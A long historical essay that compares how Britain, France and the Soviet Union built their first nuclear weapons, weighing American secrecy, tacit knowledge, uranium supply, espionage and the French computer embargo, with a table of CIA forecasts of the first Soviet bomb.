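Penney planned to copy the American plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Its shell of high explosive surrounded a heavy uranium casing, called the tamper, which held the plutonium core. The explosive was divided into shaped blocks called lenses, which had to detonate almost simultaneously to squeeze the core evenly from every side. A small device at the centre, the initiator, contained the radioactive metal polonium and released neutrons to start the chain reaction.

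The members of the British mission had left their written records at Los Alamos, as the Americans required. Back in Britain they compiled a working manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating most of the laboratory's work. Fuchs remembered the most, and had also taken papers with him. Together they could list the bomb's components clearly and explain the principle behind it, but they could not remember the detailed numerical results of the experiments, so Penney's staff had to repeat the experiments.

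The members of the British mission lacked some of the knowledge they needed. None of them could make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. The mission had taken no part in the work on polonium, so the new team had to learn its chemistry from the beginning. They discovered that specks of polonium could travel through the air, pushed along by their own radiation, and tightened the safety rules. Windscale built a special plant to extract the metal, but it didn't start operating until June 1952.

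The British had trouble even with familiar parts of the bomb. They were confident that they could design explosive lenses, but they found no way to stop the blocks from shrinking unevenly in their moulds, so they filled the gaps with PVC adhesive tape. The uranium tampers came out of the furnace with flaws that needed repair. The designers of the firing circuits often had to invent new assembly methods, which the women on the production line then had to practise until they could carry them out reliably.

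Penney also gave up trying to copy the Nagasaki bomb exactly. The Americans had assembled it on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete weapon. They wanted the crew to insert the core in flight, then began to worry that this might set off a chain reaction too early. Penney changed the design in September 1950 and again in 1951, when he left a gap between the tamper and the core. The tamper gathered speed as it crossed the gap and struck the core harder, but the new design was less tolerant of irregularities in the explosion, and the lenses were already irregular. Trials in the summer of 1952 reassured the British that the flaws were small enough.

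Britain had hoped to test the bomb at the American proving grounds in the Pacific, but the Americans turned down the request in October 1950. The Admiralty had already suggested the Monte Bello Islands, off the north-west coast of Australia. Attlee asked the Australian prime minister, Robert Menzies, for permission, and the Australian government formally agreed in May 1951. In June 1952 the frigate HMS *Plym* took the bomb on board while Penney's team was still waiting for enough plutonium for the core. Staff at Windscale had to take extraordinary measures to meet a deadline of 1 August, helped by an improved design that needed 15 per cent less plutonium than planned. The core followed by air.

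The test, Operation Hurricane, took place on 3 October 1952. The team exploded the bomb inside the hull of the *Plym* because the government wanted to know what a bomb hidden in a ship would do to a British port. The explosion was equivalent to about 25,000 tons of TNT (25 kilotons) and left a crater 300 metres wide in the seabed.

### Why Los Alamos veterans still found it hard

Few countries could have started with a better-prepared team, yet the British took five years from the decision of January 1947 to build a bomb, longer than the Manhattan Project. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) use the history of several programmes to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. They think a later team has to do something closer to reinventing the bomb than to copying it. They even suggest that if every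 designer stopped work and trained no successors, the weapon would in an important sense become uninvented.

The physicists of the Manhattan Project had assumed the opposite. In an article for The Independent, the two sociologists write that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised the physicist Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Many of the laboratory's staff ended up working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

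British planners made a similar mistake in November 1944, when they expected a post-war research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), the whole programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff at the start of 1952, of whom over 1,000 worked on the weapon. Penney's first estimate had been 220.

The case is strongest where the veterans knew what a component should be like and still could not make it, as with the lenses. Drawings would not have been much use with blocks that shrank in the mould, but an afternoon with someone who had cast hundreds of them might have helped. A few of the British difficulties, however, came from a lack of written information. Penney's staff had to reproduce numerical results that were on file at Los Alamos, and a single shipment of documents would have supplied them.

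The long timetable is weaker evidence. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves point out that other British government bodies were slow to release skilled people, and that Britain had less to spend on fissile material than the Americans. However quickly the weapons team worked, no bomb could have gone off before Windscale delivered a core in the summer of 1952. Every new nuclear power's first test also seems to have succeeded, which they concede is evidence against the strongest form of their argument. Given enough time and people, a capable team can evidently recover the knowledge it lacks.

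The Act denied Britain documents at Los Alamos that would have made some British experiments unnecessary, and it ended the working visits through which British engineers could have learned what the documents didn't cover. Losing the visits probably did more damage, since the plants depended on skills that the British mission had never had a chance to learn.

### What it cost and what it produced

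According to Gowing and her collaborator Lorna Arnold, Hinton's organisation spent £72 million between 1946 and 1953, Harwell almost £27 million, and Penney's weapons establishment just over £9.5 million, less than a tenth of the total. As in the Manhattan Project, most of the money went on producing fissile material. The programme accounted for 11 per cent of the Ministry of Supply's spending over the period. For comparison, Britain's entire defence budget in 1948 was £600 million.

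This was economical for what it achieved, but the resources were hard to find. In early 1947 a coal shortage was closing factories across the country. Penney's growing staff came partly from other weapons projects, some of which the government cancelled, and in 1950 he fought a long bureaucratic battle to keep specialists who were also wanted for the guided missile programme. He took over a new site at Aldermaston in Berkshire that April, but did not get its plutonium building until April 1952. A uranium shortage also forced Britain to cancel a further reactor in 1949.

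The RAF received its first atomic bombs, named Blue Danube, in November 1953, more than a year before it had an aircraft that could carry them. Penney wanted the air force to have them early so that crews could learn to handle and service them. *First Waltz*, a history of the weapon, describes these first bombs as hand-crafted prototypes rather than a durable and reliable deterrent, and notes that Britain deployed Blue Danube before testing it. When the new bombers were coming into service in 1956, they had, in Brown's words, only "a few fission bombs", although the chiefs of staff had wanted 200 by 1957. Britain had passed Penney's test of a first-class power but still relied on American weapons for its protection.

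### Did secrecy contribute to the Windscale fire?

On 10 October 1957 workers at Windscale found that the first pile was on fire. It burned for three days and spread radioactive material over Britain and the rest of Europe. The main danger was iodine-131, which collects in milk and can cause thyroid cancer. The authorities destroyed the milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland for around a month. Estimates based on the radiation released suggested that the fire would eventually cause about 100 extra deaths from cancer, but more recent studies of the population have not found such an increase.

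The fire began during an operation to release energy stored in the graphite. Neutrons knock carbon atoms out of their places in the crystal, and each displaced atom holds a little energy. This displacement, called the Wigner effect after Eugene Wigner, also distorts the graphite. If the graphite later becomes warm enough, the atoms fall back and give off their energy as heat, sometimes very quickly. Operators can release the energy gradually by annealing, which means deliberately heating the pile so that the atoms return to their places.

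The British knew about the Wigner effect before they built Windscale. Portal learned in 1946 that it had almost shut down the reactors at Hanford, and Groves advised him that year not to build a reactor at all. In 1948, after the two governments agreed to resume limited technical exchange, the American reactor designer Walter Zinn came to Britain with crucial information. The British redid their calculations and changed the arrangement of the graphite blocks, which were already being machined. American scientists also warned that a sudden release of the stored energy could start a fire.

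Britain lacked experience with large graphite piles. The Americans had been running them since the war, while Windscale's operators first encountered the problem as an unexplained rise in temperature in the second pile. They improvised a routine of regular annealing, which worked for a time, but the energy became harder to release over the years. Damn Interesting's *The Windscale Disaster*, a popular history, points out that the designers had not planned for annealing, so the instruments tended to mislead the operators. The strongest argument for blaming secrecy is that fuller access to American data in the late 1940s might have led to better instruments and a planned annealing procedure.

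By 1957, however, the operators had years of their own experience, and the decisions that most increased the danger were recent and British. The government urgently needed tritium, a form of hydrogen, for its hydrogen bomb programme. Windscale therefore loaded the first pile with new cartridges containing lithium and magnesium, which burn easily, and reduced the cooling fins so that the fuel ran hotter. Managers dismissed the technical staff's warnings. The changes created hot spots that the thermometers missed, because they were placed for the original pattern of heat in the core. American records could not have helped the operators predict where these hot spots would form, because Windscale had just altered the pile. In the same year, Windscale also lengthened the interval between anneals, which gave the energy more time to build up.

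EBSCO's reference article *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation* attributes the overheating that led to the fire to operating errors during the release that began on 7 October. But Nuclear Engineering International reports that Arnold, who later studied the government's formerly top-secret papers, concluded that the precise cause was still unclear. Given her conclusion, no one can confidently claim that one missing piece of information caused the accident. The known British decisions are enough to explain it, and secrecy at most made a bad outcome somewhat more likely.

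The Act may have affected Britain more by limiting its access to helium than by limiting its access to information. Helium does not support combustion, whereas the air that cooled the Windscale piles supplied a fire with oxygen. If the United States had been willing to sell helium, Britain might have built a pile much less able to burn. But it might still have chosen air, because Hinton expected the simpler design to save a lot of time and money.

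The filters on top of the chimneys were one British precaution that did work. While the chimneys were being built, the physicist Terence Price warned that a fuel can might break open and burn, so Cockcroft ordered the filters. Many of Cockcroft's colleagues thought they were a waste of money and called them Cockcroft's Folly. During the fire, the filters caught about 95 per cent of the radioactive dust.

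Harold Macmillan, who had become prime minister that January, had the reports on the accident heavily censored because he feared the details would damage nuclear relations with the United States.

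## How did France build a bomb with less wartime knowledge than Britain?

France tested its first atomic bomb on 13 February 1960, more than seven years after Britain. Its atomic program began in 1945 with five scientists who had returned from the Montreal project, none of whom had worked at Los Alamos. But for most of the next decade, French governments did not ask for a bomb, which explains more of the gap than anything the United States withheld.

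### A reactor and a few milligrams of plutonium

De Gaulle's provisional government founded the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the French atomic energy commission, in October 1945. Its first scientific head was the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie. In 1939 he, Halban, Kowarski and Francis Perrin had secretly registered three patents on the chain reaction, including one for improving explosive charges. Pierre Billaud, who later coordinated preparations for the first French test, writes that weapons were among the CEA's tasks from the start, but that military work did not really begin until the early 1950s.

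According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2006), the Manhattan Project's intelligence section wrote a series of reports in 1946 on French atomic research, the French search for uranium, and the possibility that French scientists would sell what they knew.

Kowarski, who had led the design of Canada's ZEEP reactor, built a similar one in an old fort at Châtillon, outside Paris. The reactor, called Zoé, started up in December 1948. It used heavy water from Norway, and its fuel was uranium oxide because the CEA could not yet make pure enough uranium metal. In 1949 Goldschmidt's chemists extracted a few milligrams of plutonium from the fuel, far less than the kilograms a bomb needs. France had now done at home the two things its scientists had learned in Canada, building a reactor and extracting plutonium.

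Joliot-Curie was a member of the Communist Party and said publicly that he would not work on weapons for use against the Soviet Union. The government dismissed him in April 1950. Perrin succeeded him as high commissioner in 1951, and Pierre Guillaumat, an engineer who favoured a French bomb, took over the CEA's administration the same year.

### The Marcoule reactors

The French parliament approved the first five-year plan for atomic energy in July 1952. *5 février 1956 : la France posait les fondements de sa souveraineté nucléaire*, an article on the French military history site Theatrum Belli, puts the plan's budget at 38 billion francs, roughly £39 million at the official exchange rate. The money was for graphite reactors at Marcoule, in the Rhône valley. The first, G1, started up in 1956 and could make about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year.

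The plan was officially civilian. *The Road to Self-Reliance of the First French Atomic Bomb* (Li, 2022) argues that the French bomb used plutonium because of civilian policy rather than for any military reason. The CEA chose natural uranium and plutonium for its energy programme based on how much uranium it could mine, what it already knew how to do and what it could afford. A uranium bomb would have required an enrichment plant, which France could not yet build.

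Gabrielle Hecht's *Political Designs*, a study of French reactors, gives the engineers a more active role. She argues that they and their managers built political aims into the reactors, partly because governments in the 1950s changed so often, and that the CEA's leaders entirely controlled the programme until the early 1950s. The two accounts are compatible. France could hardly have chosen another fuel in 1952, but a research programme did not need reactors on this scale, and a country that built them would have bomb material within a few years whether or not its ministers had asked for it.

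Guillaumat also had to protect this possibility from European treaties. The planned European Defence Community, a joint army of six Western European states, would have limited French plutonium production to 500 grams a year. The French parliament rejected the treaty in August 1954. Guillaumat then fought proposals for Euratom, the European atomic energy community, that would have required the other members' consent to any French bomb.

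### Preparing a bomb without deciding to build one

On 26 December 1954 the prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, met ministers, soldiers and atomic officials to discuss nuclear weapons. Historians often date the French weapons programme from this meeting, but it produced no public decision, and Mendès France later maintained that he had only agreed to continue the studies. The officials treated the meeting as permission. Within days the CEA had a weapons office under Colonel Albert Buchalet, with the deliberately vague name Bureau of General Studies. Billaud joined when it had five employees.

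Mendès France lost power in February 1955. His successor, Edgar Faure, said publicly in April that France would not develop atomic weapons. On 20 May his defence minister and the minister responsible for the CEA signed an agreement that gave the CEA the job of developing them. The army's armaments department had wanted that job. The defence budget paid for the work, but the CEA reported directly to the prime minister. Billaud credits this unusual independence with keeping the work going as governments fell.

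Buchalet bought separate sites for work on explosives and nuclear materials. The explosives centre was at Vaujours, north-east of Paris, and the nuclear physics and metallurgy laboratories were at Bruyères-le-Châtel, to the south. Full-scale explosive tests needed more space, so the CEA cleared a First World War battlefield in Champagne. It put plutonium work in a thinly populated part of Burgundy.

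Lawrence Scheinman, an American political scientist who studied the period in the 1960s, concluded that a small group of administrators, officers and politicians had moved France towards the bomb while governments avoided the question. The sequence of events supports him, but ministers signed the agreements and provided the money, so they knew what they were paying for even when they denied it.

The Suez crisis made the bomb easier to defend politically. In November 1956, American pressure forced Britain and France to abandon their invasion of Egypt, while the Soviet Union made nuclear threats against both. Guy Mollet, the Socialist prime minister, had been unenthusiastic about a French weapon when he took office that January, but his government backed it after Suez. The weapons office soon employed 600 people. The commission's own chronology of its weapons work (CEA, 2025) lists a second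 agreement with the armed forces in 1956, covering 1957 to 1961, and a second five-year plan for atomic energy in 1957.

On 11 April 1958, Prime Minister Félix Gaillard, who had steered the 1952 plan, gave the first firm order for a test. France was to be ready to explode a device in the first quarter of 1960 if the government approved it. Gaillard's government fell four days after the order. When de Gaulle returned to power in June, he inherited a programme that already had a site, a staff and a date, and he confirmed the order.

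The bomb exploded on a 100-metre tower near Reggane, in the Algerian Sahara. Its official yield was about 70 kilotons, though Billaud gives 65; the first British bomb yielded 25. The French designers had aimed for between 60 and 70 kilotons, and some experts suspect they used extra plutonium to make sure of success.

### How much of the delay came from missing knowledge?

Britain took six years and ten months from approving its plutonium plants, in December 1945, to its first test. France took seven years and seven months from the vote on the 1952 plan to its first test. The two tests were seven years and four months apart, and France's later start accounts for all but about nine months of that gap.

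The nine months do not measure how much delay secrecy caused. France had some advantages that Britain had lacked, since the nuclear powers had published a good deal about reactors and chemistry by the mid-1950s, especially at a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955. But Britain had been trying to build a bomb from early 1947, while France spent much of the interval without a clear instruction to do so. If the French order had come in 1952 instead of 1958, France might well have matched or beaten the British time.

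Penney's team, which included people who had helped to design the American bombs, took five years and nine months from the ministers' decision to the first British test. Buchalet's office had nobody with that experience, yet it took just over five years from the Mendès France meeting to the first French test. This counts against the idea that a weapons team without veterans is bound to be much slower. It does not refute MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about tacit knowledge, because the French designers had plenty of time to learn while they waited for plutonium from the extraction plant at Marcoule, which did not start until 1958.

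France received one piece of American help before its test. In early 1958 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, secretly allowed a French mission to visit the Nevada test site. The visitors learned how to measure and analyse a nuclear explosion but nothing about bomb design, and Billaud says the visit helped only with analysing the 1960 tests. Congress relaxed the Act for Britain that year on terms that left France out. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 422d Meeting of the National Security Council* records the secretary of state, Christian Herter, explaining that France would have to show it could do more than set off a single bomb.

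American secrecy probably made the CEA's early years harder, because section 10 of the McMahon Act also blocked industrial information, and the CEA had to work out for itself how to make pure uranium and graphite. But secrecy doesn't seem to have caused France's late start on a bomb, because in the late 1940s France had no weapons programme that American documents could have shortened. The country was rebuilding after an occupation and fighting in Indochina, and Joliot-Curie and most other French scientists opposed a bomb.

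### Britain refuses to help with enrichment

Secrecy did put France at some disadvantage in uranium enrichment. In 1954 and 1955 the CEA asked the British for help in building a gaseous diffusion plant. Britain had just started its own plant at Capenhurst and was the only possible supplier outside the United States. It refused after the Americans objected.

The objection had some basis in the wartime agreements. Much British knowledge of gaseous diffusion came from the joint project, and Britain had agreed at Quebec not to pass such information to third parties without American consent. Britain also had its own reason to comply, because the McMahon Act had cut it off from American weapons information and helping France would have put its efforts to regain access at risk. American secrecy therefore kept information from France partly by limiting what Britain would share.

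After Suez, France signed agreements with West Germany and Italy on joint weapons work. De Gaulle ended them in 1958, and France built an enrichment plant at Pierrelatte alone. Washington worried for years that Germany might acquire the bomb through this project. In May 1964 the State Department's executive secretary, Benjamin Read, told the White House there was no sign of French attempts to bring the Germans or Italians in (Read (1964), in *NSAM 241 on Report on French Gaseous Diffusion Plant*).

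Pierrelatte did not produce weapons-grade uranium until 1967. With British help, France would probably have had it sooner and more cheaply. The refusal did not delay the first bomb, which used plutonium.

### NSAM 294 and the refusal of computers

By the 1960s France had the bomb and wanted missiles, submarines and a hydrogen bomb. American restrictions shifted from information to equipment. *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013) reports that the United States had already refused in 1958 and 1959 to transfer an inertial guidance system, which steers a missile without outside signals. In August 1963 President Kennedy made all American assistance conditional on France bringing its nuclear policy into line with the McMahon Act and integrating into NATO.

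The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (NSAM 294, 1964) turned this into an instruction for every department that controlled exports. The United States opposed any new national nuclear force unless its owner assigned it to NATO and agreed to use it only for the alliance, except in a supreme national emergency, but de Gaulle wanted a force under French command. Officials therefore had to block any sale, exchange of information or joint research likely to significantly affect the timing, quality or cost of French warheads or strategic missiles, and anything that would identify the United States as a major supplier. The rule covered private companies and transfers through third parties, but officials were not to unduly restrict cooperation in other fields.

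This was much broader than section 10 because it could stop the sale of an ordinary commercial product based on who would use it.

Dean Rusk, Herter's successor as secretary of state, had to apply it within months. France had asked for 63 kilograms of uranium-235 under a 1959 agreement on fuel for a submarine reactor, and two American computer sales were also awaiting a decision. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Rusk described NSAM 294 as a restatement of existing policy and recommended supplying the uranium. He wrote that refusing would cause the French "only minor technical inconvenience" but that they would see it as a broken promise. He could not yet decide about the computers. No intergovernmental agreement covered them, so the decision depended on whether blocking the sales would hinder French weapons work enough to justify interfering with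 trade.

The United States did eventually interfere, by refusing the CEA an export licence for one of the large computers that the American companies Control Data and IBM had announced in 1964. Mounier-Kuhn dates the refusal to May 1965, though other accounts say May 1966. In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the American treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, reached a compromise that let the CEA's civilian side, but not its weapons division, buy large computers. The civilian side received a Control Data 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360/91 the next year.

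Fowler cited American policy and the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere as grounds for the refusal. The treaty's members had promised not to help anyone carry out such a test. A decade later, the American officials Lodal and Sonnenfeldt reviewed the file and saw little basis for applying the treaty to computers (*Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*). The real reason for the refusal was the policy in NSAM 294.

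The embargo targeted one user in a friendly country, and most French buyers could still import American computers. France had 148 large computers in 1969, more than any other country in Europe. The embargo also depended on French honesty, because the same organisation ran the permitted machines and the prohibited work.

### The Plan Calcul

In July 1966 the French government launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to create a national computer industry. It set up a government office for computing and a new company, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII). Accounts of the plan often present it as a response to the American refusal, which angered French officials and strengthened the case for public spending.

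The embargo was not the only cause of the plan. General Electric had taken over Bull, the leading French computer maker, in 1964, and French officials were writing confidential reports on the industry by 1965. The plan's contents are also hard to explain as a response to the embargo. As Mounier-Kuhn points out, CII's main task was to produce a range of medium-sized machines for management, and the very large computer that a weapons laboratory might have wanted remained a vague project. The plan's most powerful machine was roughly equal to a middle-sized IBM model of the mid-1960s.

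Kuo's *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study based on the programme's archives, finds that the government had hoped to avoid running the industry like a state arsenal but ended up as its funder, entrepreneur and customer. In 1975 France gave up on an independent CII and merged it with the partly American Honeywell-Bull. The embargo had helped to create a competitor that the United States did not want, but CII never ended France's reliance on American computers.

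### Why the hydrogen bomb was late

France exploded its first thermonuclear weapon on 24 August 1968, eight and a half years after its first atomic bomb. Britain had taken four years and seven months, and China less than three years. The computer embargo came in the middle of the French interval, but the timing alone does not show that it caused the delay.

Billaud, who directed the weapons laboratory at Limeil from 1962 to 1966, blames French officials instead. The Defence Ministry refused to pay for thermonuclear research. The war in Algeria was expensive, and the armed forces wanted fission warheads quickly for the Mirage IV bomber and then for missiles. When the designers proposed a thermonuclear warhead for the future submarines, the army asked for a large fission one. De Gaulle, who had remarked mildly in 1962 that such things took a lot of time, confirmed the army's choice in May 1963.

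De Gaulle changed his mind when he realised that China might build a hydrogen bomb before France. In January 1966 he told Alain Peyrefitte, the minister responsible for the CEA, that the first hydrogen bomb test had to take place by 1968, while he was still in office. His prime minister, Georges Pompidou, did not share the urgency and asked Peyrefitte that September, "What does it matter anyway?" The ministry still gave the work no separate budget, but Peyrefitte put the scientists under intense pressure, and Billaud was the first to lose his post.

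The French scientists knew that hydrogen bombs worked, and roughly how large and powerful the American ones in Europe were, but not how to arrange the weapon so that the fusion fuel would burn efficiently. In April 1967 Michel Carayol, an engineer at Limeil, found the answer that Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had reached in the United States in 1951. His superiors largely ignored it. In September a conference at the CEA's centre in Burgundy added his design to the tests planned for the following summer, alongside two designs that later proved to be dead ends.

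Two weeks later, William Cook, who had directed British thermonuclear work in the 1950s, gave brief technical information to the French military attaché in London, whom he had approached earlier. It showed the French that Carayol was right, and they dropped the other designs. Billaud thinks Cook acted with his government's approval, because Britain wanted to join the Common Market and de Gaulle was blocking it. The French government had not asked for the information, and de Gaulle was reportedly astonished to hear of it.

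Billaud estimates that the hint saved one or two months. He had reasons to play it down, since Carayol's design built on one of Billaud's own proposals and Billaud had resented the politicians' interference. But Carayol's paper was five months old when Cook's hint arrived, and his design was already on the test schedule, so the hint cannot have saved years. It did more to end the argument inside the CEA than to supply missing knowledge. Full access to American designs, which the McMahon Act ruled out, would have saved much more time, because the laboratory had pursued the wrong approach for years.

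The evidence that the computer embargo caused a delay is weak. Limeil already had powerful American computers, including an IBM Stretch. Computing time was still scarce, and it caused a crisis in June 1965, when the head of the fusion group wanted all of it for a new program. Billaud removed him because Billaud thought the problem was conceptual and better code would not solve it. Carayol's idea grew out of odd results that colleagues had noticed in their calculations, and it came six months before the first Control Data 6600 reached even the civilian CEA. A faster machine might have produced those results earlier, but Billaud does not list the lack of one among the causes of the delay.

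American officials later claimed only a modest effect for the policy. In 1976, after the United States had secretly begun to help the French programme, Henry Kissinger asked President Ford to let the French weapons division buy a more advanced Control Data computer. Kissinger wrote in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* that refusing would not stop France from developing its nuclear forces, "though it may slow that process somewhat". He noted that the French could try to get by with a combination of several less advanced American computers they already owned.

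## Did American secrecy slow the Soviet Union?

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, four years after Hiroshima and three years after Truman signed the McMahon Act. It was a copy of the plutonium bomb that the United States had dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet agents had obtained a detailed description of that bomb in 1945, so the Act came too late to protect the design. The main things the Soviet Union still lacked in 1946 were uranium and the plants to process it.

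### What Moscow learned before August 1946

Soviet physicists were working on the theory of a bomb before any spy helped them. In 1941 the Leningrad physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material. They used a paper that Peierls had published in 1940, which was also the basis of his secret memorandum with Frisch. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, says that the German invasion that June kept them from publishing the result (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018).

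American secrecy gave Moscow one of its early clues to the American nuclear project. The physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to ask for a Soviet one. A 1995 review of Holloway's history in The New York Review of Books leaves open whether the letter made a difference, because Soviet intelligence already had better evidence.

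That evidence came from Britain. In the autumn of 1941 John Cairncross, one of five Cambridge graduates who spied for Moscow, passed on the MAUD report. Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap, and the German army was advancing on Moscow, so the Soviet leaders did nothing for a year. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who ran it, read the report that autumn and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

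The most valuable source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born communist who had become a British citizen in 1942 and went to Los Alamos with the British mission in 1944. He told Moscow about implosion and explained that plutonium required it because so many plutonium atoms split spontaneously that a simpler bomb would go off too early. Soviet scientists had no plutonium, so they could not have measured the spontaneous splitting themselves. In June 1945 Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the bomb. He left Los Alamos in June 1946.

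Two Americans at the laboratory also spied. Theodore Hall, a Harvard-trained physicist who was 19 when the first bomb exploded, gave Moscow his own detailed description of the plutonium bomb, along with several processes for purifying plutonium. David Greenglass, a machinist there until February 1946, knew much less but passed on what he could. Nunn May provided information from Montreal.

The American government published a good deal itself. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project that Groves had commissioned from the physicist Henry Smyth. It described the project's methods of making fissile material but left out implosion. Soviet scientists used the report to help choose among those methods.

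All these leaks came before the Act, and Congress did not know about the worst of them when it voted. Wellerstein dates an early sign of a serious breach at Los Alamos to December 1946, when the American codebreaker Meredith Gardner partly deciphered a 1944 Soviet cable listing scientists who worked there. Spying was already a crime, and heavier penalties could not recover the secrets the Soviet Union already had.

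### How Soviet scientists used the material

Soviet leaders had good intelligence during the war but did not hurry to build a bomb. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Stalin made the bomb the state's top priority on 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima. The bombing, a public event, sped up the project more than four years of secret reports had.

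Khariton, who became the chief designer of the bomb, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly. They could not be sure that Fuchs was reliable, so Khariton's team checked everything itself. Kurchatov was not allowed to tell most of his colleagues that he had intelligence reports. He gained a reputation for remarkable intuition by proposing promising lines of research at meetings, and the physicists then did the research without knowing that someone had already done it.

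The Soviet team therefore learned from the reports which approaches to try and which to avoid. Kurchatov wrote that the reports had let his project bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the problem, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). But they did not provide the skill to make the parts. Even with Fuchs himself, Penney's team in Britain struggled to cast explosive lenses.

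### Why uranium and plant set the pace

In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get uranium. It had hardly prospected for the metal, while the Manhattan Project had ore from the Belgian Congo. Groves had ordered the bombing of the plant near Berlin that made uranium metal for the German project, and American troops had removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany about to enter the Soviet zone.

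Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, searched Germany in May 1945 and found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov said this find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. In 1946 the Soviet authorities learned of large uranium deposits in the Erzgebirge, the mountains on the southern edge of their occupation zone in Germany. Most of the early project's uranium came from Eastern Europe.

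Much of the work was mining. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people were involved in the project in 1951. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, and over 100,000 more prospected or mined in the Soviet Union. The weapons laboratory and all the nuclear plants together employed about 100,000.

The experimental reactor started on 25 December 1946, four years after the first American one. A reactor to produce plutonium followed in June 1948 near Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, but technical problems forced a long shutdown. Uranium enrichment went worse, and the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Kurchatov had promised a bomb in 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that they would miss the date. The bomb was about two years late by the project's own schedule, although its designers had known what to build since 1945, so the delay was evidently not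 due to a lack of design knowledge.

The uranium shortage was partly the result of Western policy. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the Combined Development Trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and that this significantly hampered the Soviet project. The Trust's effect faded as prospectors discovered that uranium was fairly plentiful. Still, the evidence that this joint Anglo-American policy delayed the Soviet bomb is stronger than the evidence that the Act's secrecy rules did.

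### How much time did espionage save?

Holloway concludes in his history that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one, which implies that intelligence saved it between one and a half and three years. He reasons that Soviet research had already gone a long way towards establishing the conditions for an explosive chain reaction by 1941, and that only advanced scientists could have made such good use of the intelligence reports. He also points out that Soviet scientists later developed the hydrogen bomb independently. Burr (2009), introducing declassified documents on the Soviet test, cites Holloway for a smaller saving of "a year or two".

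Two people with opposite reasons to exaggerate gave similar estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet Union. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. He thought only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the weapon, and that Fuchs had known all about it (*Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*). Flerov, who had worked on the first Soviet bomb and might have been expected to defend its scientists, told an interviewer that the spies had saved one or two years at most. He added that Soviet workers still had to work everything out and make the explosives, reactors and plutonium themselves (Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017)).

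Other estimates of the time saved by spying vary more. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a range of six months to two years for Fuchs alone, while History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* calls two years conservative. In the 1990s, some former Soviet intelligence officers claimed most of the credit for the bomb. Khariton and Smirnov rejected that claim in *The Khariton version*, and scientists published secret records to show what they had done themselves. The scientists admitted that intelligence had kept them from pursuing approaches that would not work.

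One to two years seems a reasonable estimate of the time that spying saved the Soviet Union, but it is an informed judgement, not a calculation. The bomb design alone cannot account for the saving, because a finished design would have been useless until the plutonium was ready. Much of the saving must have come from knowing which plants to build. Kurchatov could follow the Manhattan Project's route and commit scarce uranium to a graphite reactor, knowing that the Americans had succeeded with one. Some of that knowledge was in the Smyth Report, an official publication that anyone could buy, so the estimate may credit spies with time that the report saved.

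### What American forecasters expected

The Soviet test surprised Washington. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Gordin and Steury, 2005) records forecasts made throughout the American monopoly.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | About 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves | 1960 to 1965, if the work was completely secret |
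| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | About 1951 |
| October 1946 | US intelligence estimates office | 1950 to 1953 |
| December 1947 | The same office, now in the CIA | Probably not before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | Unchanged |

The last of these reports went out five days before the test. The forecasts had become less accurate over time. The first had at least treated 1950 as a normal possibility. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee expected a Soviet bomb by January 1951.

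In October 1949 Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA director, told the congressional committee on atomic energy that his agency had been wrong by only a few months about when the Soviets would have a bomb. McMahon, now the committee's chairman, read out the agency's estimate of mid-1953. Another senator asked how the Soviets could have "stumble[d] on to the very best way to do this job" without help from somewhere.

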